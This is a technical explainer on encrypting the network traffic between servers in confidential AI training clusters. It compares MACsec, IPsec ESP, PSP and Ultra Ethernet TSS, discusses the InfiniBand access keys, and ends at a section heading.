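# Encrypting the network between servers in confidential AI training clusters

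## What travels between the servers of a training cluster, and who could read it?

Developers train large AI models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) because a single GPU has neither the memory to hold such a model nor the speed to train it in a useful time. The GPUs exchange intermediate results throughout the run. Within a server or rack, these results travel over short, very fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Between servers or racks, they travel over the scale-out fabric, a network of InfiniBand or Ethernet cables and switches. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of a reference design for its clusters, specifies a separate Ethernet network for storage and management traffic.

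Many developers rent their training clusters and ordinarily have to trust the cloud company not to look at their data. Confidential computing reduces the need for that trust by using hardware features that keep a machine's operator from reading or changing what the machine processes. These features protect data inside a server, but not after it leaves for the network. Extending the protection to the network requires encrypting traffic between servers without slowing training, and checking that each server is communicating with the right machine.

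### What the GPUs send

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. For each batch of text, the GPUs compute a gradient, which contains one number per weight and gives the direction and size of the next adjustment. The amount of data sent over the network depends on how the developers divide the work. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) derives these amounts for a small model similar to GPT-2.

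In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. Before every update, the GPUs sum the gradients from all copies, in an operation called an all-reduce, so that every copy applies the same change and stays identical. The gradient has one number per weight. At two bytes per number, it takes up 256 MB in the tutorial's example. For a model with a trillion weights, it would take up 2 TB, spread over the GPUs that share one copy.

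Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of the model on different GPUs, and each GPU passes its activations (the intermediate results of its layers) to the next. One transfer is B × T × d × s bytes, where B is the number of text sequences in the batch, T the number of tokens in each, d the width of the model's internal vectors and s the bytes per number. In the example this is 32 × 1,024 × 768 × 2, or about 50 MB, and gradient data of the same size comes back. Tensor parallelism splits single layers across GPUs and needs an exchange several times per layer, so engineers usually keep it inside a server.

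The scale-out fabric carries mostly gradients and activations. It also carries weights in runs where each GPU stores only a slice of the model and fetches the rest from the other GPUs. The training text and the checkpoints that save the whole model at intervals mostly travel over the storage network.

### One gradient exchange, step by step

On NVIDIA hardware, the NCCL software library usually organises these exchanges. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces how it works. For a large all-reduce among k GPUs, NCCL arranges the GPUs in a ring and cuts the gradient into k segments. Each GPU sends one segment to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the result on. After k − 1 hops, every GPU holds one segment with the complete sum. The GPUs then pass these finished segments round the ring until every GPU has all of them. In total, each GPU sends 2(k − 1)/k times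 the size of the gradient, or 448 MB for a 256 MB gradient and eight GPUs.

Every hop between servers relies on remote direct memory access (RDMA). Ordinary network traffic passes through the operating system, which uses processor time to copy the data between buffers. With RDMA, one machine's network interface card (NIC) reads the data directly from memory, and the other machine's NIC writes it directly into memory.

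Before an RDMA transfer, a program registers a stretch of memory, which lets the NIC access it and yields a remote key, a number that a peer must present to read or write there. The program also creates a queue pair, a send queue and a receive queue that form one end of a connection. The programs at both ends then swap queue-pair numbers, starting sequence numbers, memory addresses and remote keys over an ordinary TCP connection, according to *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026). A remote key controls access to memory and is not an encryption key. A write request carries it across the network in readable form.

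One hop then runs as follows:

1. The sending GPU puts a chunk of the gradient, up to 512 KiB, into a buffer in its own memory. It posts a request to a queue in the CPU's memory, as *MCCL* (2026) also describes.
2. A helper thread on the CPU polls that queue. It writes a work request for the NIC, with the local buffer, the remote address and the remote key, and alerts the NIC by writing to one of its registers.
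3. The NIC reads the chunk out of GPU memory over PCIe, the bus that connects devices inside a server. This shortcut is GPUDirect RDMA. Without it, the GPU has to copy the chunk into CPU memory first.
4. The NIC cuts the chunk into packets and adds headers, and the switches forward the packets by those headers.
5. The receiving NIC checks the queue-pair number, the sequence number and the remote key, and writes the data into the memory of the remote GPU.
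6. A final write notifies the receiving side that the chunk is complete. The remote GPU adds its own values and starts the next hop.

The CPUs handle only the requests. The gradient itself never enters CPU memory.

Some clusters shorten this procedure with SHARP, a technology in which the switches add up the gradients themselves. Hu and colleagues mention it as an option for networks with suitable switches. With ordinary encryption, a switch can add the gradients only if it can read them.

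### InfiniBand, RoCEv2 and their speeds

InfiniBand is a network technology with its own adapters, switches and packet format, and it supports RDMA natively. RoCEv2 brings the same RDMA transport to Ethernet by placing InfiniBand's transport headers inside UDP packets, which ordinary routers can forward. A RoCEv2 packet that begins an RDMA write contains the Ethernet, IP and UDP headers; a transport header with the queue-pair and sequence numbers; a header with the remote address, remote key and length; and then the data and two checksums. The checksums detect accidental damage but involve no secret, so anyone who alters a packet can compute new ones.

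Network makers give speeds in bits per second and memory makers in bytes per second, and a byte is eight bits. NVIDIA's reference design for its GB200 systems uses InfiniBand at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s). According to NVIDIA, the later GB300 system has 72 GPUs and 72 network ports of 800 Gb/s, so each GPU gets 100 GB/s. The current generation is Vera Rubin, which NVIDIA lists as in full production. Each of its GPUs has two 800 Gb/s links. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the total as 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s), or 200 GB/s, and *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) gives the same figure for InfiniBand and Ethernet. AMD promises up to 2.4 Tb/s per GPU, or 300 GB/s, for its Helios rack. The Next Web reported that mass production of Helios would begin in the second quarter of 2027.

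All of these speeds are for one direction, and a port can send and receive at full speed at the same time. Published figures often add the two directions together. NVIDIA's specification lists 0.45 TB/s of networking per GPU, which counts both directions and probably includes a share of the rack's separate data processing units. AMD's figure of 43 TB/s for a whole rack also counts both directions; 72 GPUs at 300 GB/s come to 21.6 TB/s each way. StorageReview's figure of "1.6 TB/s" for the Vera Rubin network card is eight times too high.

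At 100 GB/s, the 448 MB from the ring example would take about 4.5 milliseconds to send.

### Why the packets are readable

*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) points out that RDMA has no built-in encryption. The usual tools cannot add it. TLS, which protects web traffic, encrypts data that a program sends through the operating system's network sockets, and software IPsec encrypts packets inside the operating system's kernel. Once an RDMA connection is running, the NIC builds packets directly from memory, bypassing both the sockets and the kernel. According to Inavolu and Hasan, TLS, its in-kernel variant and in-kernel IPsec all fail to cover this traffic.

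A program could encrypt the data on the CPU before handing it to the NIC, but that would bring back the copying and processor work that RDMA is designed to avoid. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the lack of TLS as one reason RDMA has stayed mostly inside clusters, where operators could treat everyone on the network as trusted. Newer NICs can encrypt packets in hardware, with protocols such as Google's PSP. Unless the operator turns on such encryption, gradients cross the network in plaintext. Avesani and colleagues observe that standard packet-inspection tools can capture and analyse RoCEv2 traffic.

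### Confidential machines, attestation and AES-GCM

A confidential VM is a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key unique to that VM and isolates from the hypervisor, the software the operator uses to run VMs. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hardware treats a disk or NIC as untrusted and denies it access to the VM's private memory. To send data, the VM therefore encrypts it in software and copies it to a bounce buffer, a shared, unprotected area of memory that the device can read.

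NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation. A confidential GPU keeps its working data in a protected region of its own memory and encrypts what it exchanges with the CPU. A hardware firewall blocks the host's access. Gu and colleagues tested this by scanning the 16 MB range through which the host normally controls an H100 GPU. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned actual values, compared with 0.02% with it on. Confidential mode has also prevented the NIC from accessing GPU memory, so confidential GPUs have not been able to use step 3 of the exchange above.

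Attestation lets a remote party check such a machine before trusting it with data. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a unique secret into each GPU. At start-up, the GPU combines this secret with measurements (cryptographic hashes) of its firmware to derive a signing key, which it uses to sign a report of 64 measurement records. The verifier follows the chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with published reference values. Passing these checks shows that a genuine GPU is running known firmware, but not that this GPU is the one at the other end of a given network connection.

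Nearly all the encryption in this field uses AES-GCM. It takes a secret key, a nonce (a number used only once, which NVIDIA's documents call an initialization vector) and a message, and produces a ciphertext of the same length as the message plus a short tag. The receiver recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key and rejects the message if the two tags differ. The tag is strictly a message authentication code, although *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes it as a digital signature. Both ends hold the same key, so a valid tag proves only that some holder of the key made the message. If many machines share the key, the tag doesn't identify which of them made it.

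The nonce must never repeat under the same key. AES-GCM turns the key and nonce into a stream of pseudorandom bits, S, and combines it with the plaintext P by exclusive-or to produce the ciphertext C = P ⊕ S. If a sender uses one nonce for two messages, both are encrypted with the same S, which cancels out: C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂. An eavesdropper who knows or guesses one message can then read the other. The repeat also reveals enough about the tags to let an attacker forge new messages. Senders avoid this by using a counter as the nonce, but the counter must not repeat even at very high packet rates. At 800 Gb/s, with 4,096 bytes of data per packet, one port sends about 24 million packets a second. Two machines that share a key and both start counting from zero would reuse nonces from the first packet.

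### Who could read or alter the traffic

Inavolu and Hasan list a passive tap, a rogue switch and another tenant as threats to unencrypted RDMA. In confidential computing, the operator's staff and anyone with physical access to the hardware also count as threats.

Someone who taps a cable can read whatever passes through it. During the second half of a ring all-reduce, each GPU forwards k − 1 of the k finished segments to its neighbour, so the link between them carries nearly the whole summed gradient. NCCL spreads its work over several rings and NICs, however, so a single cable may carry only part of the total. An eavesdropper who had one copy of the weights and knew the training algorithm's settings could apply the captured sums to follow the model as it changes. If the run sends weights over the network, the eavesdropper can read them directly.

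Gradients can also reveal training data. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that an attacker can reconstruct images and sentences from the gradient of a small batch. A gradient summed over hundreds of thousands of tokens should hide single examples far better. But on the first hop of a ring, a GPU sends its values before any other GPU has added to them, so the averaging is weakest there.

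A compromised switch is worse than a tap, because it handles many links and can change what it forwards. NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch, built for Vera Rubin clusters, has a capacity of 102.4 Tb/s, equal to 128 ports at 800 Gb/s. Whoever controls such a switch can drop, replay or rewrite packets and recompute the checksums. Altered gradients would change the weights in every copy of the model. A crude change would probably make the training run fail, but a small and steady one could in principle steer the model without anyone noticing. Encrypting each cable separately does not prevent this, because the switch decrypts each packet before forwarding it.

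Another tenant of the same cloud normally cannot see the victim's packets if the operator has separated the tenants properly, but it can try to send forged ones. A receiving NIC accepts a write based on its queue-pair number, sequence number and remote key, all of which an attacker can guess or read in plaintext traffic. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) cites earlier research that found it simple to hijack RDMA connections despite these checks. A successful forgery writes data of the attacker's choice into the victim's memory.

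The operator's administrator has the strongest position. Gu and colleagues assume an adversary who controls the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, who can reflash a GPU's firmware or move it to a different VM, and who can read any memory that the confidential VM does not protect. The administrator can also configure the NICs and copy traffic at a switch. In an unprotected cluster, the administrator can simply read the weights from memory. Confidential VMs and GPUs prevent this, so the network becomes the obvious next target. An administrator could also add or substitute a machine in the training job, so that the other servers encrypt their data correctly but send it to the wrong machine.

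A person with physical access to a server can insert a probe on the PCIe bus between the GPU and the NIC. Even if the NIC encrypts outgoing packets, it first receives them over PCIe, possibly in plaintext. NVIDIA intends its confidential mode to withstand basic attacks on the bus, such as this one, but not sophisticated attacks. Gu and colleagues count opening the chip package to probe its memory as one of the sophisticated attacks.

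Encryption leaves message sizes and timing visible in all of these cases. Because training traffic is regular, an observer who sees 50 MB transfers at fixed intervals learns something about the model's dimensions. The operator can also stop the run at any time by cutting the power or the network, and confidential computing does not protect against this.

A scheme for protecting the fabric against these adversaries has to meet two demands. First, it must encrypt data inside attested hardware and software on the sending side and decrypt it only inside equally verified hardware and software on the receiving side, using keys that no other machine can obtain. Second, it must run at full bandwidth, now 800 Gb/s per port and 1.6 Tb/s per GPU in each direction. The GPUs work in step, so a shortfall on even a few links matters. Avesani and colleagues note that a small number of slow workers can delay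 the entire job. Plaintext RDMA already provides the bandwidth and TLS through the CPU can provide the encryption, but getting both at once is difficult.

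## Which protocols can encrypt Ethernet traffic between servers?

Four protocols could encrypt RDMA traffic on an Ethernet fabric. MACsec encrypts the traffic on each cable separately, while IPsec ESP, PSP and UET TSS encrypt packets from one endpoint to the other. IPsec ESP is a general internet standard, and Google designed PSP for its own data centers. TSS, the Transport Security Sublayer, is part of Ultra Ethernet Transport (UET), a new RDMA protocol from a consortium set up by AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and other companies. All four normally use AES-GCM, so they differ mainly in which bytes they protect and where they decrypt the packet.

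An unprotected RoCEv2 packet from the middle of a long RDMA write has this layout, with sizes in bytes:

```
Ethernet 14 | IPv4 20 | UDP 8 | transport 12 | data | checksum 4 | frame checksum 4
```

The first packet of the write has another 16 bytes for the remote address, remote key and length. In the layouts below, braces enclose the part the protocol encrypts.

### MACsec

MACsec (IEEE 802.1AE) works on Ethernet frames, one level below IP. The sending port inserts a header called the SecTAG after the two MAC addresses, which identify the ports at either end of the link, and encrypts everything behind it:

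```
MAC addresses 12 | SecTAG 8 or 16 | { type 2 | IPv4 20 | UDP 8 | transport 12 | data | checksum 4 } | tag 16 | frame checksum 4
```

According to Nokia's *MACsec 802.1AE header*, the SecTAG includes an association number that selects the key, a packet number, and an optional identifier for the sender's channel. The packet number keeps the AES-GCM nonce unique and lets the receiver recognise replayed frames. IEEE test vectors show that the authentication tag also covers the MAC addresses and the SecTAG, so anyone with access to the cable can read these fields but can't change them undetected. The same test vectors include a mode that authenticates frames without encrypting them, so an operator's statement that MACsec is switched on doesn't show that the traffic is encrypted.

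MACsec's weakness is that it leaves traffic unencrypted inside the switches. A switch needs the IP header to choose an outgoing port, and MACsec has encrypted that header. So the port at the end of each cable decrypts the frame, the switch forwards it in plaintext, and the outgoing port encrypts it again with the next link's key. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), a paper by UET's designers, illustrates a three-level fabric with 64 endpoints in four groups. A packet from one group to another goes up to the top level and back down, crossing six encrypted cables and passing through five switches in plaintext.

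An operator who controls one of those switches can therefore read everything that passes through it, or change a gradient before the outgoing port computes a new tag. The receiving server will find the tag valid, because the tag proves only that the last switch sent the frame.

MACsec can run directly between servers if the switches between them don't change the MAC addresses. But RoCEv2 and UET fabrics are usually routed, and each router replaces both MAC addresses, which would invalidate MACsec's integrity tag.

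MACsec is not enough for a customer who doesn't trust the operator, but it still protects well against someone who taps a cable, especially where the fibre leaves the building. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* gives direct connections and links through service providers as MACsec's main uses. MACsec hides more from a tap than the end-to-end protocols do, because it encrypts even the IP addresses. It covers every frame on the link, including the messages that switches exchange about routes and the congestion marks that end-to-end protocols must leave open to change. It also suits switches that sum gradients, because they need plaintext. An operator can run MACsec underneath an end-to-end protocol, but this adds a second set of headers and a second round of encryption.

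### IPsec ESP

The Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP) of IPsec starts behind the IP header, which stays readable, so routers can forward the packet without decrypting it. Between two servers the natural choice is transport mode. With AES-GCM it produces this layout:

```
Ethernet 14 | IPv4 20 | ESP 8 | nonce part 8 | { UDP 8 | transport 12 | data | checksum 4 | trailer 4 } | tag 16 | frame checksum 4
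```

*IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005) defines the 8-byte header as two numbers, the Security Parameters Index (SPI) and a sequence number. The receiver uses the SPI to find the packet's security association, and so its key. The sequence number counts the packets. ESP authenticates both numbers but can't encrypt them, since the receiver needs them before it can decrypt anything. The trailer contains padding, its length and the type of the encrypted header.

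The tag doesn't cover the IP header in front. Switches can therefore set congestion marks there, and so can an attacker.

The sequence number in the header has 32 bits. If replay protection is on, the sender has to set up a new association with a new key before packet number 2³². A busy 800 Gb/s port, sending 24 million packets a second, reaches that number in three minutes. Kent recommends 64-bit sequence numbers for fast links. The packet still carries only the lower 32 bits, and each end keeps track of the upper 32.

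ESP's tunnel mode also encrypts the original IP header and puts a new one in front. Companies often run it between two gateways. The traffic between each gateway and its servers is then plaintext, which would expose gradients inside the data center. In transport mode, the packet stays encrypted until it reaches the receiving server. For RDMA, that server's NIC has to decrypt it.

Tunnel mode can help hide message sizes. ESP allows the sender to pad packets and send dummy ones, but according to Kent this generally works only if the encryption also conceals the real source and destination. On a training fabric, the padding would use bandwidth that the GPUs need.

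Transport mode has its own drawback on such a fabric, which is that all the traffic between two NICs may end up on one route. Where several equally good routes lead to a destination, a switch picks one by hashing header fields, usually the IP addresses, the protocol and the UDP ports. RoCEv2 senders vary the UDP source port so that different connections take different routes, but ESP encrypts the UDP header, so the switch can no longer use the port. Engineers can work around this by setting up a separate security association for each route and having the switches hash the SPI, or by adding an outer UDP header, which adds 8 bytes to each packet.

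### PSP

Google based PSP on IPsec but changed how the receiver handles keys. According to the Linux kernel's *PSP Security Protocol*, the receiving NIC doesn't store a key for every connection. It recomputes the key for each packet from a secret of its own and information in the packet header, so its memory use stays the same however many connections it has. In transport mode, an RDMA packet inside PSP has this layout:

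```
Ethernet 14 | IPv4 20 | UDP 8 | PSP 16 | { UDP 8 | transport 12 | data | checksum 4 } | tag 16 | frame checksum 4
```

The PSP header consists of 4 bytes of type, length and version fields, a 4-byte SPI and 8 bytes for the nonce. The tag covers this header but not the outer IP and UDP headers. Because the outer headers include UDP, the sender can vary the source port, which lets switches spread the traffic over several routes as they do for ordinary RoCEv2.

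The crypt offset field in the header sets where encryption begins. A sender can use it to leave the start of the inner packet authenticated but readable, which helps engineers diagnose network faults. But on RoCEv2 traffic, an offset long enough to expose all the headers of an RDMA write's first packet would also expose the remote key.

The plaintext reappears in the receiving NIC.

### UET TSS

UET doesn't use the InfiniBand transport headers that RoCEv2 retains. It has a delivery header of 12 bytes, which holds the packet's sequence number, and a semantics header of 44 bytes, which identifies the job, the process and the place in memory that the data is for. Every packet contains the full target address, so the receiving NIC can write packets to memory in any order. With TSS the layout is:

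```
Ethernet 14 | IPv4 20 | UDP 8 | TSS 12 or 16 | { delivery 12 | semantics 44 | data } | tag 16 | frame checksum 4
```

The TSS header has one byte of type and flags, a 3-byte number identifying the secure domain (the group of NICs that share a key), an optional 4-byte number identifying the sender, and an 8-byte counter. The nonce combines the sender's number, or its IPv4 address, with the counter, so two NICs that share a key produce different nonces even if both start counting from zero.

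The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's specification (2025) lets the administrator set where authentication and encryption begin. It recommends encrypting everything after the TSS header. The authentication tag must also cover any field used to derive the key, such as the source IP address. Switches change the congestion marks and hop counter in an IPv4 header, but both come before the source address, so authentication can begin at that address and leave them out.

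The IP addresses, UDP ports and TSS header stay readable on the cable, so an observer can tell which machines belong to the same secure domain and count the packets each one sends. Attacks based on such observations are outside the specification's scope.

TSS must handle packet trimming, an optional feature of UET. When a switch has no room for a packet, it can cut off the payload and forward only the front part, so that the receiver learns of the loss at once and requests the packet again. Trimming also removes the tag, so the receiver can't check what remains. It can still decrypt it, because AES-GCM combines each byte with its own piece of the pseudorandom stream, but an attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted header. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium therefore allows NICs to use trimmed packets only for congestion control and retransmission, and they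 must not open a connection or place data in memory. A standard ESP receiver would discard a trimmed packet.

The specification also limits how many times an attacker can guess a valid tag. Once the number of packets with wrong tags passes a threshold, the NIC has to drop all traffic in that domain and alert the manager. Someone who can inject enough forged packets could use this rule to halt a training run.

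The consortium's threat model treats the switches as untrusted and assumes that an attacker can insert, delete, copy and modify packets anywhere in the network. It also assumes that part of each NIC is trustworthy. Implementers have to decide how to verify that part, authenticate each NIC, distribute keys and secure the path from the NIC to the rest of the server. For that path, Hoefler and colleagues point to TDISP, the PCIe standard for admitting a verified device into a confidential VM's trust boundary. TSS therefore keeps the switches from reading gradients, but it can't establish that the server receiving them is trustworthy.

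### What the headers cost

Encryption leaves the length of the data unchanged, so the cost in bandwidth comes from the extra headers and tags. Besides its own bytes, every Ethernet frame takes up the time of another 20 bytes on the cable, for a preamble and a gap. A plain RoCEv2 packet therefore uses 82 bytes in addition to its data, and a plain UET packet uses 122. If the data takes up P bytes, the plain packet's other bytes come to h and the protocol adds e, the useful data rate falls by

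e / (P + h + e).

For PSP, e is 8 + 16 + 16 = 40 bytes. With 4,096 bytes of data, the loss is 40 / 4,218, or 0.9%, and the useful rate on an 800 Gb/s port falls from 784 to 777 Gb/s. With 256 bytes of data, the loss is 40 / 378, or 10.6%, and the rate falls from 606 to 542 Gb/s.

| Protocol | Bytes added | Loss at 4,096 bytes | Loss at 256 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec, short SecTAG | 8 + 16 = 24 | 0.6% | 6.6% |
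| MACsec, long SecTAG | 16 + 16 = 32 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| IPsec ESP, transport mode | 8 + 8 + 4 + 16 = 36 | 0.9% | 9.6% |
| IPsec ESP, tunnel mode | 36 + 20 = 56 | 1.3% | 14.2% |
| PSP, transport mode | 8 + 16 + 16 = 40 | 0.9% | 10.6% |
| UET TSS, short header | 12 + 16 = 28 | 0.7% | 6.9% |
| UET TSS, long header | 16 + 16 = 32 | 0.8% | 7.8% |

The percentages for TSS are relative to a plain UET packet, which is already larger than a RoCEv2 packet. With 256 bytes of data, plain UET has a useful rate of 542 Gb/s, the same as RoCEv2 inside PSP, and TSS reduces it to 504 Gb/s. For certain messages, UET has shorter semantics headers of 32 and 20 bytes, which reduce the size difference. Its designers accepted larger headers because they expected relatively large packets. If a UET network uses the optional 4-byte checksum at the end of each packet, the TSS tag can replace it, so TSS adds a net 24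 or 28 bytes.

Gradient traffic is close to the large-packet case. NCCL sends chunks of up to 512 KiB, and a full chunk fills 128 packets of 4,096 bytes. Small packets are mostly notifications and acknowledgements. The headers therefore use about 1% of a training run's bandwidth or less in every mode except the ESP tunnel, and the choice between protocols should depend on other factors. These figures assume that the NIC can encrypt at line rate, which depends on the hardware.

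### Replay protection and packet spraying

Encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker from recording a packet and sending it again. The copy is identical to the original, so its authentication tag is valid. A replayed RDMA write could put part of an old gradient back into a GPU's memory after the GPU has started a later training step.

ESP detects replayed packets with a sliding window. The receiver stores the highest sequence number it has accepted and a window of bits that record which numbers up to that one have been accepted. If a packet's number is higher, the receiver checks the tag and moves the window forward. If the number falls inside the window, the receiver accepts the packet only if its bit is unset. If the number falls below the window, the receiver drops the packet because it no longer has a record of whether that number was accepted. The ESP standard recommends a default window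 of 64 packets.

This works well as long as packets arrive roughly in order. They do on ordinary RoCEv2, because all the packets of one connection follow the same route. The drawback is that two heavy connections can land on the same route by chance and get half the bandwidth each. In the 64-endpoint example of Hoefler and colleagues, 16 routes join any two endpoints in different groups, so two random choices collide 6.25% of the time. Within a group there are only four routes, so they collide 25% of the time.

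Packet spraying avoids such lasting collisions. The sender gives each packet a different value in the field where the UDP source port would be, and the switches distribute the packets over all the routes. UET was designed around this technique. Lockwood's *Ultra Ethernet* mentions another protocol that uses it, Multi-Path Reliable Connected, which Microsoft developed with NVIDIA and OpenAI.

Sprayed packets overtake one another, and at 800 Gb/s a short delay can push a packet out of an ESP receiver's window. The port sends 24 packets per microsecond, so the default window of 64 packets covers 2.7 microseconds. When trimming is on, UET's congestion control aims by default for a queueing delay of up to three-quarters of the basic round-trip time. This is 9 microseconds for a round trip of 12 microseconds, which the specification uses as a reference value. A packet that waits that long while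 others find an empty route arrives about 216 packets late. The receiver would discard it as too old, and the sender would have to retransmit it even though nothing was wrong with it.

A larger window solves the problem but uses more memory. With 1,024 bits for each of 10,000 peers, the windows alone take up 1.3 MB, and the NIC has to consult and update them for every packet. The sender could also use a separate association, with its own window, for each route, but this multiplies the number of keys. Kent also lets the receiver switch the check off without asking the sender. If several senders share an association, ESP offers no replay protection, because they have no common counter.

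MACsec avoids the conflict because it numbers the frames on each link separately, and frames on a single link arrive in the order the port sent them, regardless of how the sender sprayed them. But this protects frames only while they are on the cable. A compromised switch can send a frame twice and give the second copy a fresh number and a valid tag.

PSP has no sequence number and no replay window, because a window takes memory for each connection, which Google wanted to eliminate at the receiver. PSP therefore tolerates any amount of reordering and relies on the protocol inside it to reject copies. This protection is weak for RoCEv2, whose 24-bit sequence numbers would wrap around in 0.7 seconds if a single connection used a whole 800 Gb/s port. A recorded packet's sequence number could then match a second time. The key would still be valid, because NICs usually change the secret behind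 PSP's keys once a day, according to the Linux kernel documentation. An attacker would have to time the copy very precisely, but one who controls a switch can delay the genuine packet. Carrying RoCEv2 over PSP safely would need an additional check in the NIC.

TSS also leaves replay protection to the layer above, but its designers also wrote that layer. UET already has to track which packets of its ordinary sprayed traffic have arrived so that it can request the missing ones, and it can use the same record to detect copies. The two ends must close a connection after just under 2³¹ packets, before its sequence numbers repeat. A single connection running at full speed reaches that limit in about a minute and a half.

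UET has no handshake, so the first data packet to arrive creates the connection at the receiver. Without a defence, an attacker could replay that packet after the connection had closed and have its old contents written to memory again. Hoefler and colleagues describe two defences. The sender can first request a random starting number from the receiver, which takes one extra round trip. Alternatively, the receiver can store the lowest number it will accept for a new connection and raise it each time a connection closes. It sends the new value to the sender, so the next connection can usually start without delay.

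UET has another delivery mode, for operations that are supposed to be harmless when repeated, in which the receiver keeps no record of the packets it has received. TSS can't prevent replays in this mode, so the Ultra Ethernet Consortium suggests adding a nonce in the application, changing keys often or disabling the mode. Only the profile for scientific computing includes it, so a NIC that implements just the two AI profiles isn't affected.

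### Why Ultra Ethernet has its own security layer

The main reason in the specification for adding a fourth protocol, TSS, is to reduce the amount of state that a NIC has to store. If 10,000 NICs may all communicate with one another, IPsec requires each NIC to have 9,999 associations for sending and another 9,999 for receiving. PSP removes the stored keys at the receiver, but each NIC still needs 9,999 keys for sending and has to obtain each one from a peer. With TSS, a NIC can manage with one key for the whole domain, plus a second during a key change.

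How much this matters depends on the traffic. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU sends to only one neighbour per ring, and IPsec could easily handle the few associations needed. It matters more for models whose layers send each token to specialised sub-networks on many GPUs, and for clusters that constantly start and stop jobs. Hoefler and colleagues had millions of endpoints in mind, far more than a training run has today. The saving also weakens security, because any machine with the domain key can read and forge the traffic of all the others.

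For training clusters, the fit with the rest of UET is a more convincing reason. UET connections are short-lived and start without a handshake, so negotiating a key for each one would bring back the delay that the designers removed. ESP would hide the field used to spread packets across routes, its default anti-replay window would reject many sprayed packets, and it would discard trimmed ones. PSP would avoid ESP's first two problems, but its receivers would still need a way to handle trimmed packets, and its senders would still need a key for every peer.

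According to the specification, the design draws heavily on PSP, IPsec and MACsec, and on two RDMA research projects: sRDMA, a scheme for encryption in the NIC, and ReDMArk, a study of attacks on RDMA's existing protections.

### What ships in 2026

MACsec and IPsec are established products, and current data center NICs such as NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 have hardware for both.

Some NICs support PSP, but general software support is limited. Linux 6.18 includes it, but only for TCP connections. The kernel has no software fallback for machines whose NICs lack PSP, and it provides no standard way to agree on keys. RDMA bypasses this part of the kernel, so encrypting RDMA traffic with PSP depends on what the NIC's maker provides.

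The TSS specification is stable, but it has less hardware support. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium published version 1.0 in June 2025 and the current version, 1.0.3, in July 2026. The consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list only one change to TSS, which clarifies how a NIC creates the mask that disguises the nonce in the simplest key mode. Rambus, which sells circuit designs to chip makers, offers a TSS engine for up to 1.6 Tb/s. That design still has to be built into a chip, and the chip into a card. AMD's Pollara 400, a 400 Gb/s NIC, is labelled "Ultra Ethernet ready", and Lockwood says it has many of UET's features. But TSS is optional, so the label doesn't show that the card can encrypt.

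TSS encrypts only UET traffic, so a cluster that runs RoCEv2 needs one of the other protocols. Rambus therefore expects NICs that support both kinds of traffic to include IPsec alongside TSS.

| | MACsec | IPsec ESP | PSP | UET TSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects traffic between | Neighbouring ports | Servers or gateways | NICs | NICs |
| Plaintext in switches | Yes, in every one | No | No | No |
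| Readable on the cable | MAC addresses, SecTAG | IP header, SPI, sequence number | IP and outer UDP headers, PSP header | IP and UDP headers, TSS header |
| Bytes added | 24 or 32 | 36 (tunnel: 56) | 40 | 28 or 32 |
| Replay protection | On each link | Optional window at the receiver | Left to the inner protocol | In UET's delivery layer |
| Packet spraying | No conflict | Needs a large window, or none | No conflict | Designed for it |
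| Status in 2026 | Ships in switches and NICs | Ships in NICs | Ships in some NICs; Linux supports TCP only | Specified; circuit designs on sale |

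## Can InfiniBand traffic be encrypted?

MACsec, IPsec, PSP and TSS encrypt traffic on Ethernet. Many training clusters instead use InfiniBand, which has no equivalent in common use. InfiniBand packets carry several fields called keys, but these are access-control tokens that cross the network in plaintext. Researchers have proposed encrypting InfiniBand traffic in the NIC or in the software above it, but have tested both approaches only at speeds far below those of a current training cluster.

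### InfiniBand's own keys

A native InfiniBand packet from the middle of a long RDMA write has this layout, with sizes in bytes:

```
local route 8 | transport 12 | data | checksum 4 | checksum 2
```

The local route header holds the addresses that switches use to forward the packet within a subnet, a group of ports and switches under common management. Packets sent between subnets also have a 40-byte header after it. RoCEv2 reuses the transport header and the first checksum.

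Each subnet has a subnet manager, a program on a server or switch that discovers the hardware, gives each port an address and fills in the switches' forwarding tables. It also assigns the ports to partitions, and only ports in the same partition can communicate. A partition key contains a 15-bit partition number and one bit for full or limited membership. Limited members can reach full members but not one another, so two tenants can use the same storage server but can't contact each other.

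InfiniBand has three other main keys:

| Key | Size | Who sets it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition key | 16 bits | Subnet manager | Which ports can communicate |
| Queue key | 32 bits | Software at the two ends | Who can send datagrams (messages outside a connection) to a queue |
| Remote key | 32 bits | NIC, when a program registers memory | Who can read or write that memory |
| Management key | 64 bits | Subnet manager | Who can reconfigure a port or switch |

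All four keys work like a password sent in plaintext. The sender copies the key into the packet, and the receiver compares it with a stored value. Neither side uses the key to encrypt the data or compute an authentication tag, so anyone who reads one packet can copy its keys into a forged packet. A partition key also doesn't identify the sender, because every port in the partition has the same number.

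In a rented cluster, the operator normally runs the subnet manager and can add a port to a tenant's partition at any time. Partitions can therefore keep tenants apart, but they don't protect a tenant from the operator.

### Guessing and forging the keys

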